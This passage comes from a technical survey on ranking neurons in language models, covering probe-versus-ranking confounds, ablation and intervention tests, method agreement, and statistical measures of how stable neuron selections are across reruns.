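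The control also has to match the shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat it, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

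### Separating the probe from the ranking

Researchers usually test a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons and reporting the probe's accuracy. That accuracy depends on both the neurons and the probe, and a strong probe can make up for badly chosen neurons. Antverg and Belinkov tried to separate these two effects.

They used multilingual BERT and tested 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, gender and case, in nine languages, including English, Finnish and Hindi. Not every language has every attribute, so using activations from layers 2, 7 and 12 gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each combination, they produced the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings, the reverse of each, and a random ranking. They then measured the accuracy of a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on the first $k$ neurons of each of these seven rankings, for $k$ up to 150.

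In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as expected. The other combinations split into two patterns that make no sense if accuracy measures the quality of the ranking. In one, once $k$ was large enough, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear probe did with its own highest-ranked ones. In the other, the Gaussian probe performed poorly, and the linear probe did better with random or even reversed neurons than the Gaussian probe did with its highest-ranked ones.

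The Gaussian probe won some comparisons only by memorising. Beyond a certain number of neurons, it was less selective than the linear probe with every ranking. Most of the part-of-speech combinations followed this pattern, and memorising helps with part of speech because pronouns, determiners and other function words form small closed sets. The reversed rankings also gave the probe plenty of useful information, since low-ranked neurons often hold much of the same information as high-ranked ones. The probe failed on attributes for which few or no informative neurons followed a bell curve, where its accuracy was sometimes lower than it would have been by always guessing the most common label.

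A fair comparison keeps the probe fixed and changes only the ranking. Compared this way, all three methods' rankings were informative, because each probe did significantly better with a ranking than with a random order, and better with a random order than with a reversed one. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian method's first few neurons than with its own, though its own ranking was better for larger sets. The Gaussian method selects neurons greedily, which can miss the best larger sets and may be why its advantage fades. The Probeless ranking usually came third.

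The random order is essential because random neurons do surprisingly well. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained linear probes on BERT to separate words with a given part of speech from an equal number of other words, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The probes averaged 81 per cent with 30 neurons picked at random and 92 per cent with 100. The top 100 neurons from Probeless gave 96 per cent, so the ranking added only four points to what random neurons achieved.

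### Whether the model uses the information

Even a perfect probe with a perfect ranking cannot show whether the model uses a property it encodes. To find out, Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons' values mid-run and looked at which words the model then predicted.

Their intervention, which they call translation, pushes a word's activations from one label towards another. The word "translation" has its geometric meaning here and has nothing to do with languages. For a word with label $z$ and a target label $z'$, each of the top $k$ neurons changes by

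$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\big)$$

where $q_i(z)$ is the neuron's mean over words with label $z$. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is largest for the top-ranked neuron, where it equals a chosen constant $\beta$, and falls to zero for the lowest-ranked. They set $\beta$ to 8 after trying values from 1 to 12. For example, if a neuron averages 0.4 on masculine nouns and 0.9 on feminine ones, and has the value 0.5 on a particular masculine noun, the full push takes it to 0.5 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.5.

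Any large enough change will make the model predict the wrong word, so the kind of error matters. Antverg and Belinkov count predictions with the "correct lemma, wrong value", where the lemma is a word's dictionary form. If they intervene on tense and "makes" becomes "made", the prediction counts. If it becomes "prepared", the intervention has also changed the lemma, and if it becomes "make", the tense has not changed as intended. A good set of neurons produces many errors like "made" and few others.

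For Spanish gender at layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons changed the gender and kept the lemma in 37 per cent of predictions. The total error rate was 49 per cent, so about a quarter of the errors were of another kind. The table gives this measure for four of the combinations at the point where moving more neurons added little, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
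|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English number, layer 12 | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |

Probeless, which had come last in the probing tests, was usually the best of the three rankings, and the Gaussian ranking was usually the worst. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it. Reversed rankings had no effect on the output. Probeless again did best in most cases in three single-language models, but in XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking was about as good. For English tense at layer 7 of XLM-R, the linear ranking reached 34 per cent and Probeless 9 per cent.

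The comparison between rankings was not quite fair, though, because translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between two class means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. For an attribute with two values, the top 50 Probeless neurons therefore receive the largest total change of any 50 neurons. Antverg and Belinkov used the same $\beta$ for every ranking and did not match the total size of the change, so some of Probeless's lead may come from larger changes. The changes are also extreme. In the example above, 4.5 is far beyond any value the neuron takes on ordinary nouns of either gender, and smaller values of $\beta$ changed fewer words. The experiment shows that the later layers respond to these neurons in a way specific to gender, but it is weaker evidence about how much those layers rely on the neurons in normal use.

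### Why ablation failed

Antverg and Belinkov also tried ablation, setting the chosen neurons to zero. Zeroing the same 50 neurons for Spanish gender gave an error rate of 1 per cent, and none of the errors were a change of gender. In most combinations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2 without affecting the output. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and". After losing 80 to 90 per cent of its neurons, it produced meaningless punctuation. In some cases, ablating the lowest-ranked neurons gave better results than ablating the highest-ranked ones.

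Several things could explain this. The remaining neurons probably still carried the gender, because the neurons share so much information. Antverg and Belinkov also did not mask any words, so the input included the word the model had to predict, and the model only had to identify that word to reproduce it with the right gender. Finally, setting a neuron to zero does not give it the value that means "feminine". In the earlier example, it moves the masculine noun's neuron from 0.5 to 0, further from the feminine mean of 0.9. This change of 0.5 is also much smaller than the change of 4 that translation makes.

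The model may therefore still use neurons whose ablation has no effect. A study of reuse could miss neurons that two tasks share, because the model can perform each task with redundant copies. A large effect is ambiguous too, because ablating always-active neurons can affect many tasks. Ablation is more informative when the researcher also ablates random sets of the same size, replaces activations with realistic values instead of zero, and measures tasks that the neurons should not affect. The experiments in the previous section that set a probe's inputs to zero also do not show whether BERT uses the neurons, because they changed only what the probe received and left BERT unchanged.

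### What agreement between methods is worth

Nobody has a list of the right neurons to check a ranking against. Fan and colleagues suggest counting each method's choices as votes, on the assumption that neurons chosen by many methods are more likely to matter. They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Three are linear probes that differ only in their penalty (L1, L2 or elastic net). The others are the Gaussian method, Probeless, and IoU, which compares the words that strongly activate a neuron with the words that have the property.

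Their first measure, AvgOverlap, is a method's average Jaccard overlap with the other methods' top neurons:

$$\text{AvgOverlap}(m) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} \frac{\lvert S_m \cap S_{m'}\rvert}{\lvert S_m \cup S_{m'}\rvert}$$

Here $S_m$ is method $m$'s top-k set and $M$ is the number of methods. The measure ignores the order of neurons within each set. NeuronVote accounts for order by giving each neuron points based on its rank under each method. These points produce a consensus ranking, and a method's score is its overlap with the top of that ranking. These are the scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons at layers 1, 6 and 12.

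| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

All the methods agree far more than they would by chance. Two sets of 50 neurons with an overlap of 0.269 share about 21. The best pairs overlapped much more than the average, with up to 66 per cent for Probeless and the elastic net and up to 64 per cent for the elastic net and L1. Probeless also did best in the last layer of BERT, where its NeuronVote score was 0.515, compared with 0.391 for the elastic net.

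But the voting methods can agree because they share a bias. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that methods with near-identical rankings could form a "lobby" and lower the score of any method that differs. Half of their voting methods are versions of the same linear probe. They consider Probeless independent of that group because it trains no classifier. But as the previous section showed, a linear probe with strong penalties and two equally common labels ranks neurons by the difference in class means, which is the Probeless score. Fan and colleagues used balanced labels and penalties of 0.01, which may well have made the rankings more similar. All six methods also use the same activations and labels, so if word identity predicts the labels, it can bias all six rankings.

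A ranking that disagrees with the others is not necessarily wrong either. The Gaussian method came last in the vote by a wide margin, yet in Antverg and Belinkov's tests its first few neurons were more useful to a linear probe than the neurons that the probe itself ranked highest. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not contradict each other directly. Greedy selection skips neurons that duplicate those already chosen, while Probeless scores each neuron separately and can list many near-copies, so the two methods can find the same information in different neurons.

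### Testing rankings by what they change

Recent studies of larger models increasingly check a ranking by intervening on its neurons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *RACE* that the details of the test matter a great deal. They ranked the MLP neurons of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, by importance to writing code, then set the top-ranked neurons to zero and measured the model's performance on code, mathematics and general knowledge.

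One ranking multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient. The paper's own method, RACE, measures how far each neuron's output points in the same direction as the output of the whole MLP layer. It uses no gradients and favours neurons whose contribution is large and consistent from token to token. Both rankings used problems from MBPP+, a set of Python exercises. The results are in per cent correct. The last column uses more neurons and a filtered version of RACE, which removes neurons that also rank high on ordinary Wikipedia text.

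| Benchmark | Unchanged model | Gradient × activation, top 5 per layer | RACE, top 5 per layer | RACE filtered, top 1% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (code) | 82.3 | 10.3 | 74.3 | 3.2 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 83.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 1.8 | 92.8 | 85.4 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 87.3 | 0.8 | 82.8 | 75.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.4 | 15.3 | 81.8 | 82.4 |
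| GPQA (science) | 45.5 | 15.2 | 45.0 | 52.5 |

The four rows besides the two code benchmarks show that the gradient ranking found neurons the model needs for almost everything. On the code benchmarks alone, the ranking would have looked successful. Unlike attribution patching, this score does not subtract the neuron's activation on an alternative input, so a neuron that is always active can rank high. Losing five neurons per layer ruined the model, whereas multilingual BERT could lose hundreds. The two experiments used different kinds of neurons and different tasks, and one wrong token among hundreds can make a program or a proof fail.

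Unfiltered RACE eliminated correct answers on HumanEval+ but took only eight points off MBPP+, the benchmark used to choose the neurons. A general loss of programming ability should have lowered both scores sharply. Ranking by mean activation alone had nearly the same effect, with 3.7 per cent on HumanEval+ and 81.8 on MBPP+, so those few neurons may affect something peculiar to HumanEval+, such as its format. Filtered RACE lowered scores on both code benchmarks and left general knowledge intact, which is much better evidence of neurons specific to code. However, the filter may discard the most interesting candidates for general-purpose neurons.

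A causal test may not measure what the model uses. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selects neurons that help a probe tell machine-written from human-written text. It then copies their activations from one kind of text into the other, in both directions, and checks whether the probe's classification changes. This is a stricter check than accuracy because it tests whether the neurons drive the probe's output. But it doesn't test their effect on BERT's own predictions, so the result concerns the information BERT encodes rather than what it uses.

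*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does measure how a single neuron affects the model's answers. On questions that require the capital of a US state, the study varied the strength of the neuron with the highest attribution score in a group that seemed to promote capitals. In most of the examples, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". As with the change from "makes" to "made", the error is specific enough to suggest what the neuron contributes. All the examples came from the same kind of question, so the test does not show whether the neuron has the same effect in other tasks.

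## Measuring how stable a ranking is

Before comparing tasks, a researcher needs to know how much the neuron ranking for a single task changes when it is recomputed on the same language model. Suppose two rankings for part-of-speech tagging, made from different samples of text, share 40 of their top 100 neurons. If a part-of-speech ranking and a sentiment ranking then share 35, the two tasks may rely on almost the same neurons, because two rankings for the same task share only slightly more. Without the first number, 35 would look like evidence that the tasks mostly use different neurons.

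Statisticians met this problem in feature selection, where "features" are the input variables of a classifier (for a probe, the neurons). Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2006), in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*, asked how much a selection changes when the training set changes, and complained that researchers had neglected the question. Many measures of stability followed. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 and noted the risk that researchers end up using whichever one makes their own method look most stable.

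### What to vary

Changing the probe seed is the easiest way to test a ranking's stability, but often the least informative. Probeless trains no probe, so it has no probe seed. A linear probe with an L2 penalty has one best set of weights, and training reaches it from any starting point if it runs long enough. A ranking that barely changes over ten probe seeds may therefore show only that training converged. Durrani and colleagues stopped after 10 passes through the data, so their weights may still have depended a little on the seed.

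The data sample matters more. The usual way to measure its effect is the bootstrap, which draws sentences at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63 per cent of the distinct sentences, some of them several times. Resampling whole sentences is better than resampling single words, because words from one sentence share a context and are not independent. Splitting the dataset into two halves is a harder test, since the halves have no sentence in common, but each ranking is then based on only half the data.

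The researcher chooses the penalty strength and the label set, so the changes they cause in a ranking are not random. A stronger penalty changes which neurons get any weight. Merging 44 part-of-speech labels into a dozen broad ones changes the sum that Probeless computes and the share each label gets in Dalvi and colleagues' merged ranking, so the top neurons can change even when the sentences are identical. If an automatic search sets the penalty, the researcher also has to decide whether to repeat the search on every sample, which tests the whole procedure, or keep the penalty fixed, which tests only the probe.

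To find out how much each source contributes, we can train several probes with different seeds on every bootstrap sample. Nogueira and colleagues proved an identity that makes the results easy to split. If each run selects $k$ neurons on average, then

$$\text{average overlap between two runs} = k - \sum_f s_f^2$$

where $s_f^2$ is the variance, over the runs, of a variable that is 1 when a run selects neuron $f$ and 0 when it does not. Every neuron missing from the average overlap is therefore one unit of variance.

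Suppose each run selects 100 neurons. Two runs on the same data sample with different seeds share 90 neurons on average, so changing the seed replaces 10. Two runs that differ in both sample and seed share 40, so changing both replaces 60. The data sample accounts for the other 50, or five sixths of the instability. Using more text might therefore make the ranking more stable, but running more seeds would not help much.

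The effects of penalties and labels are best measured by comparing settings on the same sample. If changing the penalty leaves 85 neurons in common while changing the sample leaves 40, the choice of penalty is a minor concern. However, changing one thing at a time can miss interactions between settings. A weak penalty may be harmless with 100,000 words but make the ranking erratic with 2,000, so the penalty comparison is worth repeating on a small sample.

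### Why near-duplicate neurons swap places

Much of the instability comes from neurons that carry the same signal. Take two neurons with a correlation of 0.99, and scale them and the label to have mean zero and variance 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the probe minimises squared error instead of the usual classification loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2)^2\big] + \lambda_1\big(|w_1| + |w_2|\big) + \lambda_2\big(w_1^2 + w_2^2\big)$$

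In one sample of text, neuron 1 has a correlation of 0.60 with the label and neuron 2 has 0.59. In the next sample, the two correlations are swapped. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the best weights are as follows.

| | Sample 1, neuron 1 | Sample 1, neuron 2 | Sample 2, neuron 1 | Sample 2, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with label | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Weight, L1 only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
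| Weight, L1 and L2 ($\lambda_2 = 0.1$) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With L1 alone, a difference of 0.01 gives one neuron all the weight, because the weaker neuron in this example drops out whenever it trails by 0.005 or more. With 100 labelled words, sampling error typically separates the correlations of two equally good neurons by about 0.01, so which one is kept is nearly random. Adding the L2 penalty keeps both neurons in the ranking, and changing the sample only reverses their order.

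Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe has the same weakness as L1. Under Probeless, two nearly identical neurons on the same scale receive similar scores, so they usually enter or leave the top-k set together. This can make Probeless more stable without making it better at identifying what the model uses.

Nogueira and colleagues demonstrated the size of this effect on 2,000 generated examples with 100 features. Fifty of the features were informative and had correlations of 0.8 with each other within each class. They fitted penalised probes to 100 bootstrap samples and scored stability on a scale where 1 means identical selections and 0 means chance. An elastic net tuned only for the likelihood of the correct labels had a stability of 0.34. A stronger overall penalty raised this to 0.98 and selected all 50 informative features in every sample, while the error rate stayed at 14 per cent.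 With L1 alone, tuning for stability as well as likelihood removed all 12 useless features from the selection, but the probe still missed 39 of the 50 informative ones.

A language model has no clean boundary between 50 useful neurons and 50 useless ones, so a gain that large is unlikely. But many of its neurons are redundant. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied BERT-era models and kept 97 per cent of the performance on downstream tasks with at most 10 per cent of the neurons. To find duplicates, they recorded every neuron's activation on the same list of words, computed the correlation $r$ of each pair, and defined the distance between two neurons as $1 - |r|$. The absolute value matters because a neuron that always goes down when another goes up carries the same information. A clustering algorithm then grouped neurons that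 were close on average.

Such clusters help diagnose an unstable ranking. If two runs share few neurons but select from the same clusters, the probe is choosing between redundant neurons. Selecting from different clusters is a more serious instability, which a gentler penalty may not fix. In a follow-up paper, Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019) addressed how to measure stability when features are correlated.

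### Overlap between two sets

The simplest measure is the Jaccard overlap. If two runs each select 100 of a layer's 768 neurons and 40 are in both sets, the sets together contain 160 different neurons, so the overlap is 40/160 = 0.25.

This number is hard to interpret because random sets overlap too. Fix the first set. Each of the 100 neurons in a random second set has a 100/768 chance of being in the first, so the expected overlap is

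$$\frac{100 \times 100}{768} \approx 13.0$$

which corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.07. If each run selected half the layer instead, random sets would share 192 neurons and score about 0.33. Jaccard overlap therefore tends to rise as the sets grow, even when the selection is pure noise.

Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, removes this effect by subtracting the expected overlap and dividing by the largest possible gain over it. For two sets of size $k$ from $n$ neurons, with $r$ shared,

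$$I = \frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n} = \frac{rn - k^2}{k(n-k)}$$

For the invented runs this gives

$$I = \frac{40 \times 768 - 10{,}000}{100 \times 668} \approx 0.31$$

The index is 1 when two sets are identical and averages 0 when they are chosen at random, whatever their size. It is negative when the sets share fewer neurons than expected by chance.

A value of 0.31 is low, but it is not due to chance. Two random sets would share about 13 neurons here, with a standard deviation of about 3.1, so an overlap of 40 is more than eight standard deviations above what chance would produce. Still, 60 of every 100 neurons change between runs. The index measures how strong the agreement is, whereas a significance test would show only that it is real.

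All overlap measures ignore order within the sets and depend on the cutoff $k$. With $k = 100$, a neuron that drops from rank 100 to 101 counts as lost, just like one that drops from rank 1 to 700. Plotting the index for many values of $k$ therefore helps. Kuncheva did this for a spam filter with 57 features. When each decision was based on enough data splits, all ten runs chose the frequency of the dollar sign first, but agreement dipped for the features that followed.

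### More than two runs

With several runs, one can average Kuncheva's index over all pairs. The index requires every set to have the same size, however, and L1 penalties and minimal neuron sets produce a different number of neurons each time. Nogueira and colleagues wanted a measure that works for sets of any size, falls as the selection becomes more variable, has fixed bounds, reaches its maximum only when all sets are identical, and has a constant average under random selection. None of the 15 existing measures met all five conditions. Jaccard fails only the last and Kuncheva's index only the first. Their own estimator, for $M$ runs on $n$ neurons, is

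$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_f s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\bar k}{n}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$$

Here $\hat p_f$ is the fraction of runs that select neuron $f$, and $\bar k$ is the average size of the selected sets. The numerator is the average variance of selection, and the denominator is the variance expected if every run chose neurons at random.

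For the two invented runs, the estimator gives 0.31 again. Both runs select the same 40 neurons, which therefore have no variance. Another 120 neurons appear in only one run, so each has $\hat p_f = 0.5$ and $s_f^2 = 0.5$. The numerator is 60/768 = 0.078 and the denominator is 0.113, so the estimate is 1 − 0.078/0.113 = 0.31. The estimator always equals Kuncheva's average index when the sets have equal sizes. It also equals Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between, for example, doctors who each sort the same patients into two groups. Nogueira and colleagues took a rough scale from research on this kind of agreement, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

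The link with kappa also provides a confidence interval. For sets of equal size, the calculation has a simple form. Let $a_i$ be the average number of neurons that run $i$ shares with all the runs, itself included. The approximate 95 per cent interval is

$$\hat\Phi \pm 1.96\,\sqrt{v}, \qquad v = \frac{4}{M^2}\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i - \bar a}{k(1-k/n)}\right)^2$$

If the $a_i$ have a standard deviation of 4 neurons and the stability is 0.31, the interval is about 0.25 to 0.37 with 10 runs and 0.28 to 0.34 with 50. With two runs of equal size, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are always equal, so the formula gives an interval of zero width however much the runs disagree. The theory holds only for large $M$. In Nogueira and colleagues' simulations with 100 runs, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value about 94 per cent of the time.

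Ten runs produce 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, so an error bar that treats them as independent will usually be too narrow. The interval also describes bootstrap samples from one dataset. If that dataset contains only newspaper text, the interval does not cover results on conversational text.

### Comparing whole rankings

Rank correlations use the position of every neuron and need no cut-off. Spearman correlation compares the two ranks of each neuron. With $n$ neurons and a difference of $d_i$ between the ranks of neuron $i$,

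$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall correlation is the fraction of neuron pairs that the two runs rank in the same order, minus the fraction they rank in opposite orders. Both measures are 1 for identical rankings and average 0 for random ones.

The trouble is that they give the unimportant neurons as much influence as the important ones. Rank-biased overlap instead concentrates on the top of the list. It computes the share of neurons that the two rankings have in common at every depth, $A_d$, and averages these with weights that shrink as the depth grows:

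$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The researcher chooses $p$ between 0 and 1. With $p = 0.98$, the average depth that counts is $1/(1-p) = 50$.

Two extreme cases with 768 neurons show how much the measures can differ. In the first, the neurons ranked 1 to 100 swap places with those ranked 101 to 200, and nothing else moves. In the second, both runs rank the first 100 neurons identically, but the order of the other 668 is random.

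| Measure | First and second hundred change places | Only the first hundred agree | Two random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, top 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Chance-corrected overlap, top 100 | −0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Kendall | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.98$ | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Spearman correlation is 0.97 when the two runs share no top neurons, and 0.34 when they agree on all the neurons a researcher is likely to use. The distortion is greater for larger models. If the rankings cover all 9,984 representation neurons of BERT, the correlations become 0.99999 and 0.03.

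Ties can make a ranking look more stable than it is. A strong L1 penalty gives most neurons a weight of exactly zero, and some software then sorts those neurons by their index in the model. Both runs will then have thousands of neurons in the same arbitrary order, which pushes the rank correlation towards 1 if that order is treated as real. A version of Kendall correlation that corrects for ties avoids this.

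Rank-biased overlap depends on $p$, so a researcher should fix $p$ in advance. It is also not corrected for chance. Its average for random rankings is $1/((1-p)n)$, which is 0.065 here but would be 0.13 for $p = 0.99$.

### A stricter idea of chance

The expected overlap of 13 assumes that any 100 neurons are equally likely. That is reasonable within one layer and often wrong for a ranking that covers a whole model. Suppose two runs each select 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons and share 120. Random sets would share 16, which gives a corrected overlap of

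$$\frac{120 - 16}{400 - 16} \approx 0.27$$

Now suppose each run took 200 neurons from layer 5 and 200 from layer 6. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer would share

$$\sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell b_\ell}{n_\ell} = \frac{200 \times 200}{768} + \frac{200 \times 200}{768} \approx 104$$

where $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the numbers that the two runs select from layer $\ell$, and $n_\ell$ is the layer's size. Against this baseline the corrected overlap is only 16/296, or 0.05. The runs agree on the layers but hardly at all on the neurons within them. Both results are worth reporting, since a repeatable choice of layer is a finding too.

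Some layers can dominate a ranking for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that their alignment scores rise with depth in both code and mathematics, so late layers would fill the top of any ranking of neurons across the whole model. They therefore select a fixed number of neurons from each layer. This also makes the stricter baseline the natural one to use.

Another baseline is to shuffle the labels and rank the neurons again. Real and shuffled labels may produce similar top-k sets. This can easily happen with Probeless, because a neuron whose values vary ten times as much as the others will show a large difference in means between almost any two groups of words. Rankings from shuffled labels could then agree closely from sample to sample, even though they identify neurons with large variance and have nothing to do with the task.

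### Five reruns in protein models

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a careful selection can change on fresh data. It studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, two transformers that read proteins as sequences of amino acids. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small changes. The models had to predict a hidden amino acid in one copy, which they could do by looking at the other.

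Pomerants and colleagues ranked components with a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the original input and an altered one. To make the altered input, they replaced every amino acid in the other copy with its most similar substitute. They first selected whole MLP blocks and attention heads, the parts of an attention block that separately move information between positions. They then ranked the neurons within the selected MLP blocks and kept the smallest percentage per layer that preserved about 80 per cent of the performance.

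Each of the five runs used a different sample of 1,000 sequences, half for selecting components and half for testing the selection. The paper calls these runs random seeds, but only the data changed between them and the models stayed the same. The table counts how many of the components that appeared in any run appeared in at least four of the five.

| Component | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |
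| Attention heads | 149 of 180 (83%) | 102 of 124 (82%) |
| MLP blocks | 45 of 47 (96%) | 32 of 35 (91%) |

The neurons recur far more often than they would by chance. Each run on ESM-3 kept about 2.8 per cent of the neurons in a layer. If the choices were random, the expected number of neurons appearing in four or more runs would be less than one out of the model's roughly 200,000. For ESM-C, it would be about 17.

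The percentages in the table make the selection look less stable than it is. They are not overlaps between pairs of runs. Their denominator includes every neuron selected in at least one run, so further reruns would make it larger. Based on the counts and the average set size, the Nogueira estimator must lie roughly between 0.5 and 0.75 for ESM-3, and between 0.35 and 0.55 for ESM-C. On the usual scale, the first range is intermediate and the second is poor to intermediate.

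Heads were clearly more consistent than neurons. The result for whole MLP blocks is less informative because the selection included most of them, so even random choices would have agreed. Pomerants and colleagues attribute the noise among neurons to selecting a fixed percentage per layer, which forces a choice among borderline neurons, and to neurons that matter only for particular proteins. The selection kept 7.6 per cent of neurons per layer in ESM-C, so there were probably more borderline cases in that model.

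They also altered the inputs in a different way, permuting amino acids instead of substituting similar ones. The new selection recovered 83 per cent of the neurons selected by the original method, and 74 per cent of those that responded to biological properties. Attribution rankings therefore also vary with the choice of alternative input, much as probe rankings vary with the label set.

Selections in other models vary as well. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues in which a related attribution method gave substantially different circuits from run to run on the same dataset. The paper's own procedure combines results over 1,000 random deletion masks before selecting a circuit. Over 40 seeds and 100 image classes, the average Jaccard overlap between its circuits was 0.973. Averaging over many random masks makes a selection more repeatable, but the test used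 image models and repeated the random masking rather than drawing new images.

### A confidence bound for each neuron

Resampling requires many rankings. RACE, the method that Wang and colleagues used to find neurons for code, instead estimates the uncertainty of each neuron's score from a single pass through the data. At every token $t$, it measures how much neuron $j$ contributes in the direction of the whole MLP layer's output:

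$$e_j^{(t)} = a_j^{(t)}\;\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{j}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{(t)}$$

Here $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{j}$ is its output weights, and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the unit vector in the direction of the layer's output. The contributions of all the neurons add up to the length of that output, and a neuron with a negative contribution reduces it.

Wang and colleagues treat the values of $e_j$ as draws from a bell curve with unknown mean and variance. They start from a weak prior centred on zero and update it with the data. The score is a lower credible bound, the value that the neuron's true mean exceeds with 95 per cent probability under this model. Neurons with a negative bound score zero. With many tokens, the bound is close to

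$$\bar e_j - 1.645\,\frac{s_j}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar e_j$ is the average over $n$ tokens and $s_j$ the standard deviation.

Suppose neuron A averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and neuron B averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 3. With Wang and colleagues' prior, A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.11 after 100 tokens. The plain average would rank B first because of a few extreme values.

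A's advantage disappears with more data, because the penalty shrinks as $n$ grows. Wang and colleagues recorded 98,560 tokens for the Python exercises in MBPP+. With that many, A would score 0.50 and B 0.58, so B would lead again even though it is more erratic. The score measures confidence that the average is positive, not consistency from token to token. In their comparison, disabling the five neurons per layer with the highest plain average of $e_j$ had nearly the same effect on code as disabling RACE's top five, with 75.1 per cent accuracy on MBPP+ and zero on HumanEval+.

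The tokens are not independent either. They come from answers to 378 exercises, and tokens in the same program tend to activate similar neurons. If activations were perfectly correlated across all the tokens in an answer, the true margin of error would be about 16 times wider than the formula gives. Resampling whole exercises would account for this.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of exercises used to rank the neurons. Each time, they disabled the top 1 per cent of MLP neurons in every layer and measured how much more this harmed performance on code than on other tasks. This selectivity rose and fell irregularly with small and medium-sized sets of exercises, and was highest with all 378. The test compares only the effects of disabling neurons, so it does not show how many of the same neurons a smaller set would have selected.

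The choice of tokens also mattered. When Wang and colleagues scored neurons on only the first token of each answer, disabling the selected 1 per cent of neurons left accuracy on MBPP+ at 70.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent when they scored neurons on all the generated tokens.

### Stable neurons and stable accuracy

A probe can reach the same accuracy in every run while using different neurons. Nogueira and colleagues' elastic nets had the same error rate at a stability of 0.34 as at 0.98. Pomerants and colleagues adjusted every run to preserve about 80 per cent of performance, so the five sets of neurons worked about equally well, but most of the neurons in their union did not recur. Durrani and colleagues' average accuracies therefore do not show whether the same 400 neurons ranked highest in each run.

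A ranking must select the same neurons each time to support a claim that a particular neuron serves several tasks, or a count of the neurons that two tasks share. Building a smaller classifier requires only that accuracy stay stable, even if the selected neurons change.

A neuron's interpretation can also vary while its rank stays the same. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the bootstrap to this problem. The method draws many samples from the dataset, finds the concept that best matches the neuron in each sample, and uses the results to build a set of candidate concepts that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. For example, if a neuron matched "plural noun" in most samples and "word ending in s" in the rest, the set would include both.

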